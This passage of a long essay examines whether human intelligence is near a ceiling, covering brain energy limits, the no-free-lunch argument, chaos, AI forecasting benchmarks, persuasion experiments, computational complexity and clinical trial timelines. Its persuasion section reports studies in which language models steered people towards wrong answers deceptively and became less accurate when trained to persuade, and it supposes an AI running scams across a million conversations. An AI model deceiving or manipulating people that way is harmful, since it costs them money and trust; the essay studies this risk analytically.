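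The argument then has to get from what is physically possible to what people can build. The exact sequence of positions that the water of Niagara Falls has just passed through is physically possible, but perhaps nobody will ever be able to repeat it. We can't fully describe where the water was, and tiny errors would soon send the copy off course. AI Impacts argues that neither problem seems to apply to intelligence. This is plausible, because a designer can use any arrangement of matter that thinks well and doesn't have to reproduce an exact one. Parents create human brains all the time, but AI Impacts rightly gives this little weight, since reproduction doesn't teach anyone how to make a different kind of mind.

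In 2022 the page's only evidence that existing methods were on the right track was AI that recognised images and wrote human-like text. The evidence is stronger today. Genewein and colleagues list an AI-built proof that the equations of fluid flow can break down under an outside force, and an AI-written proof, in a form that a computer can check, of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture about the power of quantum computers. Mathematicians had worked on both problems for years without solving them. They might have succeeded eventually, so the proofs support the claim that machines can work faster than people more strongly than the claim that machines can have ideas no person could. But the proofs do show that people's best results were not the best possible.

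### Constraints that a computer does not share

The human brain had to fit in a head small enough for birth and run on the energy in food. It uses about 20 watts, roughly as much as a dim light bulb. Its cells fire at most a few hundred times a second, and signals travel between them at up to a few hundred metres per second. When a person dies, whatever they have not taught or written down is lost.

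DeepMind's report lists six advantages of digital systems, all of which grow as computers improve: faster input and output, faster internal processing, larger working memory, the ability to move to different hardware, exact copying, and direct sharing of what copies learn. The table compares these advantages, and a few physical differences, with the brain's constraints.

| The brain | A digital system | What reduces the advantage |
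|---|---|---|
| Must fit inside a skull | Can fill a warehouse | Data has farther to travel |
| Runs on about 20 watts | Can draw as much power as its owner can buy and cool | Electricity and chips cost money |
| Neurons fire at most hundreds of times a second | Chips run at about 2 billion cycles a second, some ten million times faster | A program may need many more steps than a brain for the same thought |
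| Signals travel at up to hundreds of metres per second | Light travels at 300 million metres per second | Chips can spend much of their time waiting for data |
| Takes hours to read a book | Reads several books in seconds | Reading doesn't replace experiments, which take real time |
| Stays in one body | Can move to a faster or more efficient computer | Somebody has to build the better computer |
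| Cannot be copied | Can be copied exactly, with everything it has learned | Exact copies also share their mistakes |
| Passes on knowledge through speech and writing | Copies can pool what they learn directly | Watching another's experience may not teach a system how to act |

Copying may matter more than speed. A person needs decades to become an expert surgeon, and the next surgeon has to start again. If one AI system learned the same skill, its owner could run a thousand copies the next day. Backups would also make its knowledge permanent. The system would have these advantages even if it were no better than a person at any single task.

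A chip that runs ten million times faster than a neuron doesn't think ten million times faster than a person, because the brain does a vast number of things at once. People recognise a complex scene in a tenth of a second to a second, which gives a neuron time for only a dozen to a hundred steps. A computer that processes the same scene one piece at a time loses much of its speed advantage.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that AI is unlikely to level off near human intelligence, "at least not when considering the intelligence of AI collectives". The qualification matters because they also consider an "abstraction barrier", the hypothesis that systems trained on human writing can recombine human concepts but cannot discover new ones. They suggest that a model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably never arrive at general relativity. If such a barrier exists, each AI might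 stay near the human level in this respect, but large groups of them would still far exceed that level through speed, memory and numbers.

### How much energy thinking needs

Physics also puts a minimum price on computation. When a computer erases a bit, two possible states become one, and the lost disorder has to go somewhere else as heat. The physicist Rolf Landauer showed that the heat is at least kT ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature, this comes to

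1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit.

At that energy per erasure, the brain's 20 watts would allow about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second. How close the brain comes to the limit depends on how much computing it does, and estimates of that vary enormously. In *Brain Efficiency*, the AI researcher Jacob Cannell assumes about 2 × 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons, each active about once every two seconds. He counts each activation as one to ten simple operations, for a total of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ a second. In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough to match the brain, and gave less than a 10% chance that it would take more than 10²¹.

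| Operations per second | Energy per operation at 20 watts | Multiple of Landauer's limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | 2 × 10⁻¹³ joules | about 70 million |
| 10¹⁵ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules | about 7 million |
| 10²¹ | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ joules | about 7 |

An operation usually erases more than one bit, so the gap is smaller than the table shows. If each operation erases 16 bits, the figure in the middle row falls from 7 million to about 400,000. Only the highest estimate puts the brain near the limit, and the lower ones still leave a great deal of room for a machine to do the same work with less energy.

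Physicists whom Open Philanthropy interviewed for Carlsmith's project doubted that the brain is anywhere near Landauer's limit. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert pointed out that a neuron uses very complicated machinery to send a single bit along its fibre. In *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), also from Open Philanthropy, Riedel said that the nerves that tell a leg to kick burn far more energy than the message requires, partly because a nerve has so many moving parts that it needs redundancy. Jared Kaplan compared using Landauer's limit to cap the brain's computation with using the world's population to cap the number of fraudulent votes in an American election. But he told Open Philanthropy that such a cap is useful for answering people who say that "we really just don't know" how much the brain computes.

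### Cannell's case that the brain is near the limit

Cannell argues that the comparison with Landauer's limit is misleading, because no working computer can come close to 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules per bit. At that energy, random heat would flip bits constantly. Reliable switching takes about fifty times as much energy.

He also thinks a synapse does something much harder than flip a bit. It multiplies an incoming signal by a stored strength, and represents these quantities as amounts of electric charge. With N charged particles, random noise is roughly the square root of N, so telling 256 levels apart (8-bit precision) takes at least 256², or about 65,000 particles. Cannell rounds this up to 100,000. At a tenth of an electronvolt each, one multiplication takes about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ joules, over half a million times Landauer's limit. For the whole brain this comes to roughly 0.1 to 1 watt. He adds up to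 a watt for sending signals along the brain's wiring, and compares the total with the brain's power use, which he puts at 10 watts. That leaves room for a roughly tenfold improvement.

If Cannell is right, the brain's slowness is a sensible design. He calculates that a brain-like computer running a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts, and one running a million times faster about 10 megawatts. The second computer would be much hotter than the surface of the sun if it were the size of a brain.

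DaemonicSigil replied in *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* that thermodynamics requires none of this extra energy use. A computer can represent a bit with plenty of energy, which keeps it reliable, and recover most of that energy when it erases the bit. It also doesn't have to multiply using large amounts of charge. DaemonicSigil calculates that the minimum energy needed to multiply two 8-bit numbers digitally is below 0.32 electronvolts, compared with thousands for Cannell's method. Moving information also requires no energy in principle, because a hard drive drifting through space can carry its data any distance without using energy.

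Cannell answered that he had meant only conventional computers, which lose the energy of every bit they erase, and agreed that he should say so more consistently. Reversible computers, which avoid most of that loss, may never be practical at room temperature, but little money has gone into finding out. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Michael Frank* (2020), Frank, a leading researcher in the field, estimated that reversible computing had received tens of millions of dollars over several decades, while ordinary computing had received trillions.

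Other critics disputed the argument even for conventional machines, after a reader offered a prize for checking it. In the thread *$250 prize for checking Jake Cannell's Brain Efficiency*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued for decades that superintelligence could destroy humanity, asked how the brain could be near the limit when each signal across a synapse uses about 10,000 molecules that the cell then has to pump back. Cannell replied that the synapse needs many particles for precision. That may explain part of the energy use, but it assumes that the brain's way of multiplying is the only practical one.

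The wiring estimate held up less well. Cannell had put the minimum for a conventional wire at about 10 femtojoules (10⁻¹⁴ joules) per bit per millimetre. One prize entry described a commercial cable 100 metres long, fed with 1 watt of signal. The cable would lose 0.906 watts as heat and could carry up to 160 billion bits a second, so each bit would use about 0.06 femtojoules per millimetre, well under a hundredth of Cannell's minimum. This shows that Cannell's figure isn't a physical limit on conventional wires. It doesn't show that brain wiring could use so little energy, because the cable is too thick to fit inside a chip or a skull.

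The organiser gave prizes to four of Cannell's critics. He wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had started out very sympathetic to Cannell and was now "much more skeptical", though he still found many of Cannell's points about design trade-offs sensible. He called himself a layman and judged the entries on whether they brought new technical arguments, so the awards don't prove the critics right. Their central point holds anyway. The brain may be a very good design for 10 watts and the materials cells can make, but that is an engineering limit, which new inventions can move.

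### A data centre can use more power

Even if Cannell is right about every number, efficiency is the wrong measure of a ceiling on ability, because it is the amount of thinking a machine does per watt, and the machine's owner can buy more watts. Cannell doesn't claim that humans are near the maximum possible intelligence, and he expects AI to transform the world. He was arguing against the idea that an AI could improve itself a millionfold overnight on the hardware it already has.

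Steven Byrnes, one of the prize winners, compared the cost of electricity with wages. An AI server that matched a person but used a thousand times as much power as a brain would draw 20 kilowatts. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs about $2 an hour, less than the minimum wage where he lives. Cannell replied that all the world's power, which he put at under 5 terawatts, would support only about 250 million such servers. He agreed that chips would run out long before electricity.

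A data centre that draws one gigawatt uses as much power as 50 million brains. Even if its machines were a thousand times less efficient than brains, it could do the work of 50,000 of them. It also avoids the heat problem, because its owner can spread the chips over a large building and cool them. Spreading them out slows communication, but a signal at half the speed of light still crosses 100 metres in under a millionth of a second, while the fastest nerve signals need about a thousandth of a second to cross 10 centimetres of brain.

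Byrnes added that the same reasoning would apply to living tissue. Someone who learned to grow brains in vats could make them far larger than a person could carry and chill them with liquid at 1°C. These brains would be no more efficient than ours, but they would not have to fit inside a human head.

None of this shows that a machine with more power is more intelligent. Genewein and colleagues note that running more copies of a system doesn't make any one of them smarter, and that simply searching through more possibilities fails in almost every realistic problem, including chess. Fifty thousand average people don't add up to one Newton, though they could do a great deal that Newton could not. How much they could do depends on the task and on how well they work together.

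### The no-free-lunch objection

Some critics reject the idea of very general intelligence on any hardware. They appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which the physicist David Wolpert proved with William Macready. Averaged across all possible problems, every algorithm does equally well, so one that does better than average on some problems must do worse on others.

To see why, suppose that three coin flips have come up heads and someone has to predict the fourth. Half of all possible sequences that start with three heads continue with heads and half with tails, so no method of prediction beats guessing when averaged over every possible sequence. François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, concluded from the theorem in 2017 that general intelligence does not exist. In his view, a human mind is specialised in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is specialised in being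 an octopus.

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel turned the theorem into a looser principle about evolution and engineering. A "superorganism" would be fitter than every existing creature in that creature's own environment. It would have to survive heat better than the bacteria of deep-sea vents, multiply faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. Hoel argues that nothing like it can exist, because adapting to one environment makes an organism worse at living in others. He thinks the same is true of minds, so specialists will always beat a mind that tries to do everything. He later granted that AI systems had become good at many tasks at once and came to expect human-equivalent general AI in his lifetime, but he still held that true superintelligence is impossible.

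Yudkowsky answered Chollet in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which he co-founded. The theorem averages over all possible worlds, and in almost all of those the past tells us nothing about the future. Our world is full of regularities. He illustrates this with Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after M heads and N tails, the chance of heads on the next flip is

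(M + 1) / (M + N + 2).

After four heads and no tails, Laplace's rule gives heads a chance of 5/6. The rule works for coins biased towards either heads or tails, and does almost as well as possible on a fair coin. A person is more general still. If the flips keep repeating the pattern heads, tails, tails, the rule's estimate only settles near a one-in-three chance of heads, while a person soon predicts each flip. So in the real world, some methods are more general than others. Human intelligence, for example, is more general than an octopus's, since it evolved on Earth but also let people walk on the Moon.

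This defeats the theorem as an argument against superintelligence, but not Hoel's principle, which doesn't depend on averaging over all possible worlds. Trade-offs between abilities are real, but a designer only has to accept one when it's no longer possible to improve both abilities. People are better than lizards at a huge range of problems, so trade-offs did not stop evolution from making a more general mind, and Hoel gives no reason to think that evolution stopped exactly where they become unavoidable. A superorganism also has to fit all its equipment into one body. An AI system can keep a thousand specialised programs and use whichever one it needs, much as humanity does with its surgeons and engineers. This takes more memory and power than any single specialist, but a data centre has plenty of both.

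### How much room there is

The main argument against a human ceiling is sound. Brains are limited in size, speed, energy and copying in ways that computers are not, and no known physical or mathematical limit falls at the level of human ability.

But the case doesn't show how far AI could surpass human ability. We can't convert a chip's ten-million-fold lead in speed into a lead in scientific ability, because no theory connects the two. Some tasks also have no headroom. A machine a million times faster than a person would still only draw at tic-tac-toe against a careful child. Nor does the case show when AI might surpass us, for the reason Hanson gave about nanotechnology. In the previous section's worked example, these arguments make a 1% chance of large headroom across most domains hard to defend, but choosing between 30% and 90% takes evidence about particular tasks.

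## Limits said to lie near the human level, and the evidence on each

A machine could far exceed people at chess, programming and mathematics and still gain little power over the world. Some critics accept that human ability is not a general limit, but argue that there is little room to improve on it in the tasks that matter most, such as predicting events and persuading people. If so, even a data centre full of AI might run a company or an election campaign only slightly better than a good team of people.

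The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will not be much more capable than people who use AI. They expect AI's capabilities to keep growing indefinitely, but they think there are few real-world tasks in which human limitations matter so much that AI can far surpass people, as it did in chess. The main limitation they name is speed, which they consider irrelevant to most work. Where speed does matter, as in controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and people stay in charge of the rest.

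Some tasks, like tic-tac-toe, are so easy that they leave little room to do better than humans. Others may be so hard that even a superintelligence would do them badly. Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, call this a "low ceiling". Critics have claimed that prediction, persuasion and hard computational problems have low ceilings. They also point out that some experiments take years, however clever the experimenter is.

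### Chaos

Heninger and Johnson's main example of a low ceiling is chaos. In a chaotic system, small uncertainties grow exponentially until they make the prediction useless. Weather simulations, for example, are fairly good for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on the usual weather for that place and season.

Heninger (2023), in *You Can’t Predict a Game of Pinball*, works through a simpler case. A ball bounces without friction between three round disks of radius R, which stand at least a distance L apart. Suppose we know the ball's path only to within a small sideways distance d. Because the disk is curved, this makes the angle at which the ball strikes it uncertain by at least d/R, and the angle at which it leaves uncertain by twice as much. By the time the ball reaches the next disk, its position is uncertain by at least

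d × 2L/R.

With R = 2 cm and L = 5 cm, each bounce multiplies the uncertainty by at least five. If we start with an uncertainty of 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about the width of an atom, it grows to about 0.04 millimetres after eight bounces. After twelve it is

10⁻¹⁰ m × 5¹² ≈ 2.4 cm.

After enough bounces, the error in the ball's predicted position is larger than the radius of a disk, so nobody can say whether the ball will hit the next one. Quantum mechanics prevents any large improvement, because knowing the ball's position more precisely makes its velocity less certain. Better instruments help little long before that limit. Someone who can place the ball to within a tenth of a millimetre can predict three bounces, and placing it a million times more precisely adds only about nine.

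Yet some people are much better at pinball than others. Heninger explains that professionals catch the ball with the flippers and aim for ramps that return it to them, so they mostly avoid the chaotic part of the board. A LessWrong commenter on *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* objected that a calculation about disks and a ball, with no player in it, cannot show how well anyone could play. Another, commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, pointed out that people deal with the weather partly by finding ways to cope with whatever comes.

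Control can sometimes remove the chaos altogether. A double pendulum, one pendulum hanging from the end of another, can swing chaotically, but a rapid vibration can hold it upright. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* uses this example and adds the more general objection that if chaos made planning impossible, it would do so for people too. To put the ceiling near the human level, someone would have to show that people have already found nearly all the regularities that help with planning. They would also have to leave room for the progress people are still likely to make without AI.

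The objection refutes the claim that chaos is a general limit. Chaos could still leave little room for improvement at a particular task, such as predicting politics, for which forecasting tournaments give some evidence.

### Forecasting

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections. They are most confident that it will not outperform teams of people or people using simple automated tools. They argue that such events have a high "irreducible error", the error that even the best possible forecaster would make because of chance, and that trained people are already close to this limit. The prediction could come true even if this argument is wrong, for example if trained people are far from the limit but AI stops improving near their level.

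The forecasting platform Metaculus tests the prediction by giving professional forecasters and AI programs, or bots, the same questions about future events. Its main comparison is between a team of professionals and a team of the best bots. A score of zero means that the two teams did equally well, and a negative score means that the bots did worse. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives these scores:

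| Season | Bot team's score against the professionals | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

If the two teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time, though this doesn't prove they are equal. The professionals still led individually. Four of the ten finished ahead of every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots made the AI team worse, and a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

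The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI with "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. It uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a forecaster gives and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* put the best AI model at 0.101 and superforecasters at 0.081. It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026.

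By July 2026, the institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction markets and forecasting platforms. These questions often require judgment about one-off events. The benchmark's other questions come from data series such as share prices, where AI has an obvious advantage because it can look up and process a lot of numbers.

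The superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the institute had to estimate how they would have done on newer questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the superforecasters worked largely alone, though teams forecast better than individuals. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the outcome, but its criticism of the questions is fair. Two of the "market" questions asked whether Lionel Messi would score more World Cup goals than Cristiano Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, neither of which tests whether AI can foresee a coup.

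Good Judgment also asks how much forecasting the AI systems do themselves. When ForecastBench gave an earlier model, GPT-4.5, the prediction-market prices for some questions, the model's answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices, so it could have got nearly the same score by copying them. In *The copier line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any forecaster on ForecastBench had done better than copying. By August 2026 the benchmark had tested 527 forecasters. Of those with enough finished market questions to judge, 442 scored worse than the price they had seen, and none reliably beat it after a correction for the number of tests. The two that came closest were one of Cassi's systems and the superforecasters' median.

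One explanation is that market prices are already close to the best possible forecast, as Narayanan and Kapoor's view suggests. Another is that a small advantage is hard to detect after correcting for 527 tests.

The Brier scores can't settle how near the limit is either. If the true probability of an event is p, even a forecaster who knows p can expect a score no better than

p × (1 − p).

Even a forecaster who knows that an event has a 9% chance has an expected Brier score of 0.09 × 0.91 ≈ 0.082, almost exactly the 0.081 that superforecasters scored in 2025. That score alone doesn't show how close superforecasters were to the limit. They were at the limit if most of the questions were about that uncertain, but far from it if better information would have made the answers nearly certain.

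Other evidence for AI is more impressive but harder to interpret. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander 2026) reports that one startup's founder said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Founders whose bots lost money have less reason to talk about it. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (De Neufville 2026) reports that in August 2026 AI systems held five of the top ten places, including first, in a Metaculus tournament that was still running. De Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that AI couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions. He now thinks it comes close, partly because careful analysis can replace much of what people do by judgment.

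Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction about forecasting has held so far. AI has matched strong human forecasters on some tests but has not clearly beaten trained teams at forecasting geopolitical events. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critique of their essay, lists forecasting and persuasion among predictions that are "now-falsified or soon-to-be falsified", but it is too early to call the forecasting prediction falsified.

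The claim that people are near the limit has much weaker support. If it is true, bots should now stop improving at about the professionals' level. The bots' gain between spring and summer 2026 was too small to distinguish from chance. A ceiling would produce that result, but so would steady progress measured over only one season. Further seasons will be more informative, as long as the professionals don't improve by relying on the bots. *AI forecasting in 2026* describes an experiment with 991 people in which an assistant based on GPT-4 Turbo made their forecasts 24–28% more accurate. AI alone may never do much better than a human team that can use the best AI, but that would not show that human judgment is close to the limit.

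Even if people already forecast as accurately as possible, AI could still be more useful by forecasting much faster and more cheaply. De Neufville says that an AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. In one tournament, a forecasting agent read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board. A government with such a system could ask for thousands of forecasts a day and update them whenever the news changed.

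### Persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They think experiments often fail to test whether people will act against their interests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, for example, AI systems tried to persuade people in conversation. Some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and had nothing to lose by it. Others could give up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often give to charity anyway. Neither test shows that an AI could talk somebody into doing something dangerous, as the researchers acknowledged.

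Manipulation may also be hard for a physical reason. Single neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically, and Heninger and Johnson think it likely that this makes some important aspects of human behaviour impossible to predict. A superintelligence that couldn't predict how someone would respond would find it harder to control that person precisely for long. They admit that nobody knows whether chaos in neurons affects the behaviour of the whole brain. Most persuasion also doesn't need such precision. An advertiser can't predict what any one viewer will do, but only has to make a purchase more likely.

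AI can change many people's minds when they have nothing to lose by agreeing. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 19 language models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Models became up to 51% more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27% more persuasive when given different instructions. Using bigger models or tailoring arguments to the individual made less difference. The methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. These gains show that earlier AI had room to improve, but participants only reported their opinions, so the experiment didn't test Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction.

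In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz. During the quiz, a chat partner tried to steer them towards either the right answer or a wrong one. The partner was either a person with a financial incentive to succeed or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024. People followed the AI's advice more often than the human persuaders', whether the advice was honest or deceptive. Those the AI steered towards wrong answers earned less as a result.

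Whether this refutes the prediction depends on what it means to act against one's self-interest. The quiz takers lost money unknowingly, because they believed the wrong answer was right. If the phrase covers only knowing sacrifice, the experiment didn't test the prediction. But a broader meaning that includes unknowing losses matters more for judging danger, because fraudsters usually deceive their victims about what is in their interest. On that meaning, the experiment is evidence against the prediction, but not strong evidence, because the human persuaders were untrained and a small loss in a quiz is little evidence of whether an AI could persuade an engineer to sabotage a power station.

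Narayanan and Kapoor also say it isn't clear how much their prediction should allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience. Yet patience could be one of AI's main advantages. A human scammer has to choose whom to spend time on, while an AI can talk to everyone for months. If a scam works on one person in 10,000, a million conversations still produce 100 victims. An AI could therefore do far more harm than a skilled person, even if it were no more persuasive in any single conversation.

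### Problems that take too many steps

Some problems need so many steps that no computer could finish them, which Walsh lists among his arguments against runaway growth in AI. He writes that even exponential improvement in computers cannot overcome some kinds of computational complexity, and that no improvement will solve undecidable problems, which no algorithm can always answer correctly.

A standard example is 3-SAT, a puzzle with n yes-or-no choices and a list of conditions. Each condition specifies a setting for three of the choices and is met if at least one of them has that setting. The task is to meet every condition. Many practical problems, such as timetabling, can be rewritten in this form. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts, which is about 10³⁰ for 100 choices. A computer a million times faster could handle only about 20 more choices in the same time, because 2²⁰ is about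 a million.

This describes the most obvious method in the worst case. When a problem is hard in the worst case, every algorithm is slow on some examples, but an algorithm can still be fast on nearly all the examples people care about. Linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits, shows the difference. A factory might use it to decide how much of each product to make from the materials it has. The possible plans form a many-sided shape, and in 1947 George Dantzig devised the simplex method, which moves along the edges from corner to corner towards the best plan. In 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty constructed examples in which the method, using Dantzig's usual rule for choosing edges, visits a number of corners that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Companies went on using the method because their problems almost never looked like those examples.

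People can also settle for a good answer instead of a perfect one. In 3-SAT, suppose that we set every choice by tossing a coin. A condition fails only if all three of its choices come out wrong, which happens with probability

1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/8.

Random guessing meets seven-eighths of the conditions on average. Walsh grants that much of AI relies on such shortcuts, but he correctly argues that their quality has limits too. The computer scientist Johan Håstad proved that finding a fast algorithm guaranteed to do noticeably better than seven-eighths on every solvable puzzle would be as hard as finding one that solves them all exactly. But this again concerns a guarantee for every puzzle, and an algorithm without one may do much better on the puzzles that arise in practice.

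Complexity limits people too, so it would leave AI little room to surpass us only if human methods were already close to the best possible. Walsh does not claim that they are. He writes that there is no reason to suppose human intelligence is near a limit, but also little reason to think the limits are far beyond it.

In mathematics, the results of 2026 show that there was a lot of room for improvement above the human level. Checking a fully detailed proof is quick, but finding one can be extremely hard because the number of possible proofs grows exponentially with their length. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Mathematicians and AI systems had resolved 32 of the top 100 in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025, when the best single year had produced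 four. Counterexamples, which can be easier to find than proofs that a statement always holds, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

In November 2026 OpenAI also released AI solutions to what Sophie Huiberts, a researcher in optimisation, called the two big open problems in that field. One, as Huiberts (2026) explains in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, was whether linear programming has a "strongly polynomial" algorithm, meaning one whose number of arithmetic steps grows only moderately with the size of the problem and doesn't depend on how many digits the numbers have. The AI found one after people had failed to for decades, a failure that might have suggested none existed.

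In the other result, an AI disproved the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a fairly short path of edges always joins any two corners of shapes like those in linear programming. The simplex method, the best-known method for linear programming, has to move along those edges, so from some starting corners no rule for choosing edges can make it fast. AI thus found a fast method for linear programming where people had failed, and also established a limit on the best-known one.

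Some of the cited limits are conjectures. The Exponential Time Hypothesis holds that the time needed to solve 3-SAT in the worst case must grow exponentially with the number of choices. Researchers have used this unproven hypothesis to argue that many other problems have no fast algorithm. Genewein and colleagues list "candidate refutations" of it among the things that AI produced in 2026, but these may fail, so the hypothesis is neither proven nor refuted. If it is false, 3-SAT might take, say, 2 to the power of √n steps instead of 2ⁿ. A 3-SAT problem with 900 choices would then need about a billion steps, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. Other problems could remain as hard as before.

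These results don't show that AI would do equally well in fields where nobody can quickly check an answer. A computer can reject a million wrong proofs in the time it takes to test one drug on one patient.

### Experiments that run in real time

In January 2020 Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. The US regulator authorised the vaccine eleven months later. An infinitely intelligent designer would have saved at most two days on the design. The rest of the time went mainly on manufacturing the vaccine, giving it to volunteers and waiting to see who fell ill.

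One proposed limit is the time experiments take, which depends on the system being studied rather than on the intelligence of the researcher. Genewein and colleagues note that experiments have to run in real time if nobody can simulate the system precisely enough, and give the weather, living organisms, economies and societies as examples. A trial of whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years takes at least five years, and a direct test of a treatment meant to add twenty years to people's lives could take decades. If finding a drug takes four years and testing it takes eight, instant discovery would cut the total only from twelve years to eight.

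Greater intelligence can still speed up medicine a good deal without making any trial shorter. Roughly nine in ten drugs that enter human trials fail. If AI could choose candidates well enough that half succeeded, the same number of trials would produce five times as many new drugs. Researchers can also run more trials at once, or measure an early sign of whether a drug works. For example, a trial can show within weeks that a drug lowers blood pressure, but proving that it prevents strokes takes much longer. Relying on early signs shortens the wait but adds uncertainty, because they sometimes mislead.

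Part of the delay is a matter of choice. Vaccine trials had usually taken years, but in 2020 companies overlapped the stages and began manufacturing before they knew the results. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) reject the claim that superintelligence would rapidly cure nearly all diseases, because clinical trials take years. But they also criticise people who end the discussion there. They want to know what prevents researchers from testing drugs in computer simulations, and how governments could redesign the institutions that approve drugs.

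Their position now depends less on the claim that human ability is close to a ceiling. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast it transforms society. They place this view between the view that superintelligence will overcome every obstacle and the view that existing professions and institutions are fixed and technology should be made to fit them.

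Kapoor and colleagues still see a weakness in AI itself, a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks where success is easy to verify and its performance on open-ended ones. In their tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents produced. The mathematics results fit this pattern, since a computer can check a proof, while judging whether a research project was worth doing takes experience and often time.

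Slow institutions are a weaker obstacle than the laws of physics, because people can reform them. They also affect some uses of AI much more than others. Drug companies need a regulator's approval, but someone who uses AI to break into a computer network does not wait for permission. Slow institutions may therefore delay AI's benefits while doing little to delay its harms.

### What the known limits leave open

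Genewein and colleagues insist that superintelligence would be neither all-knowing nor all-powerful, and list six kinds of fundamental limit:

| Kind of limit | What it restricts | How people or machines can work around it |
|---|---|---|
| Physics | How fast signals travel, how fast matter can compute, how much information fits in a space, and how little energy computing can use | Most of these limits are far above what brains and chips do today |
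| Real time | How soon an experiment gives a result | Run experiments in parallel, or simulate some of them |
| Physical manipulation | Which arrangements of matter anyone can build, and how fast | Choose a different design that does the same job |
| Ignorance | How precisely anyone can measure, predict and control a system | Collect better data, or choose plans that work whatever happens |
| Complexity | Which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time | Use methods that are fast on typical cases, or accept approximate answers |
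| Logic | Which questions any algorithm can answer, and which statements it can prove | Answer particular cases, even if no method answers them all |

Their list does not include the last column, but they make a similar point about complexity, that approximate methods often need far less computing than the worst case requires. Physical limits can be far above the human level. Bremermann's limit, for example, restricts a kilogram of matter to about 10⁵⁰ bits of computing a second, which is about 10³⁵ times the 10¹⁵ operations a second that Carlsmith thought probably enough to match a human brain.

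Genewein and colleagues admit that it is hard to predict from these limits whether a superintelligence could do particular things, such as cure ageing, simulate a complete human brain, or restore the climate and biodiversity to their pre-industrial state. A treatment that stops ageing may not exist, even though no known law of physics forbids one. The limit on real time implies only that proving such a treatment works would be slow.

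Heninger and Johnson argue that chaos could make it far harder, and perhaps impossible, to emulate a brain on an ordinary computer. If neurons amplify tiny uncertainties, a simplified model of each neuron may not be good enough, and the simulation might have to include proteins or even atoms. It may therefore be impossible for any machine to predict exactly what a person will think next week, but a program does not need to copy a person's brain exactly to think as well as that person.

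## Whether human-level AI would carry progress much further

Even if machines could far exceed people at most tasks, human-level AI might bring such machines little closer, because each improvement could be harder to find than the one before. Thorstad, who develops this doubt at length, grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence. He disputes only the "singularity hypothesis", which holds that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude (factors of ten) more intelligent than the average person.

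### How fast an explosion has to be

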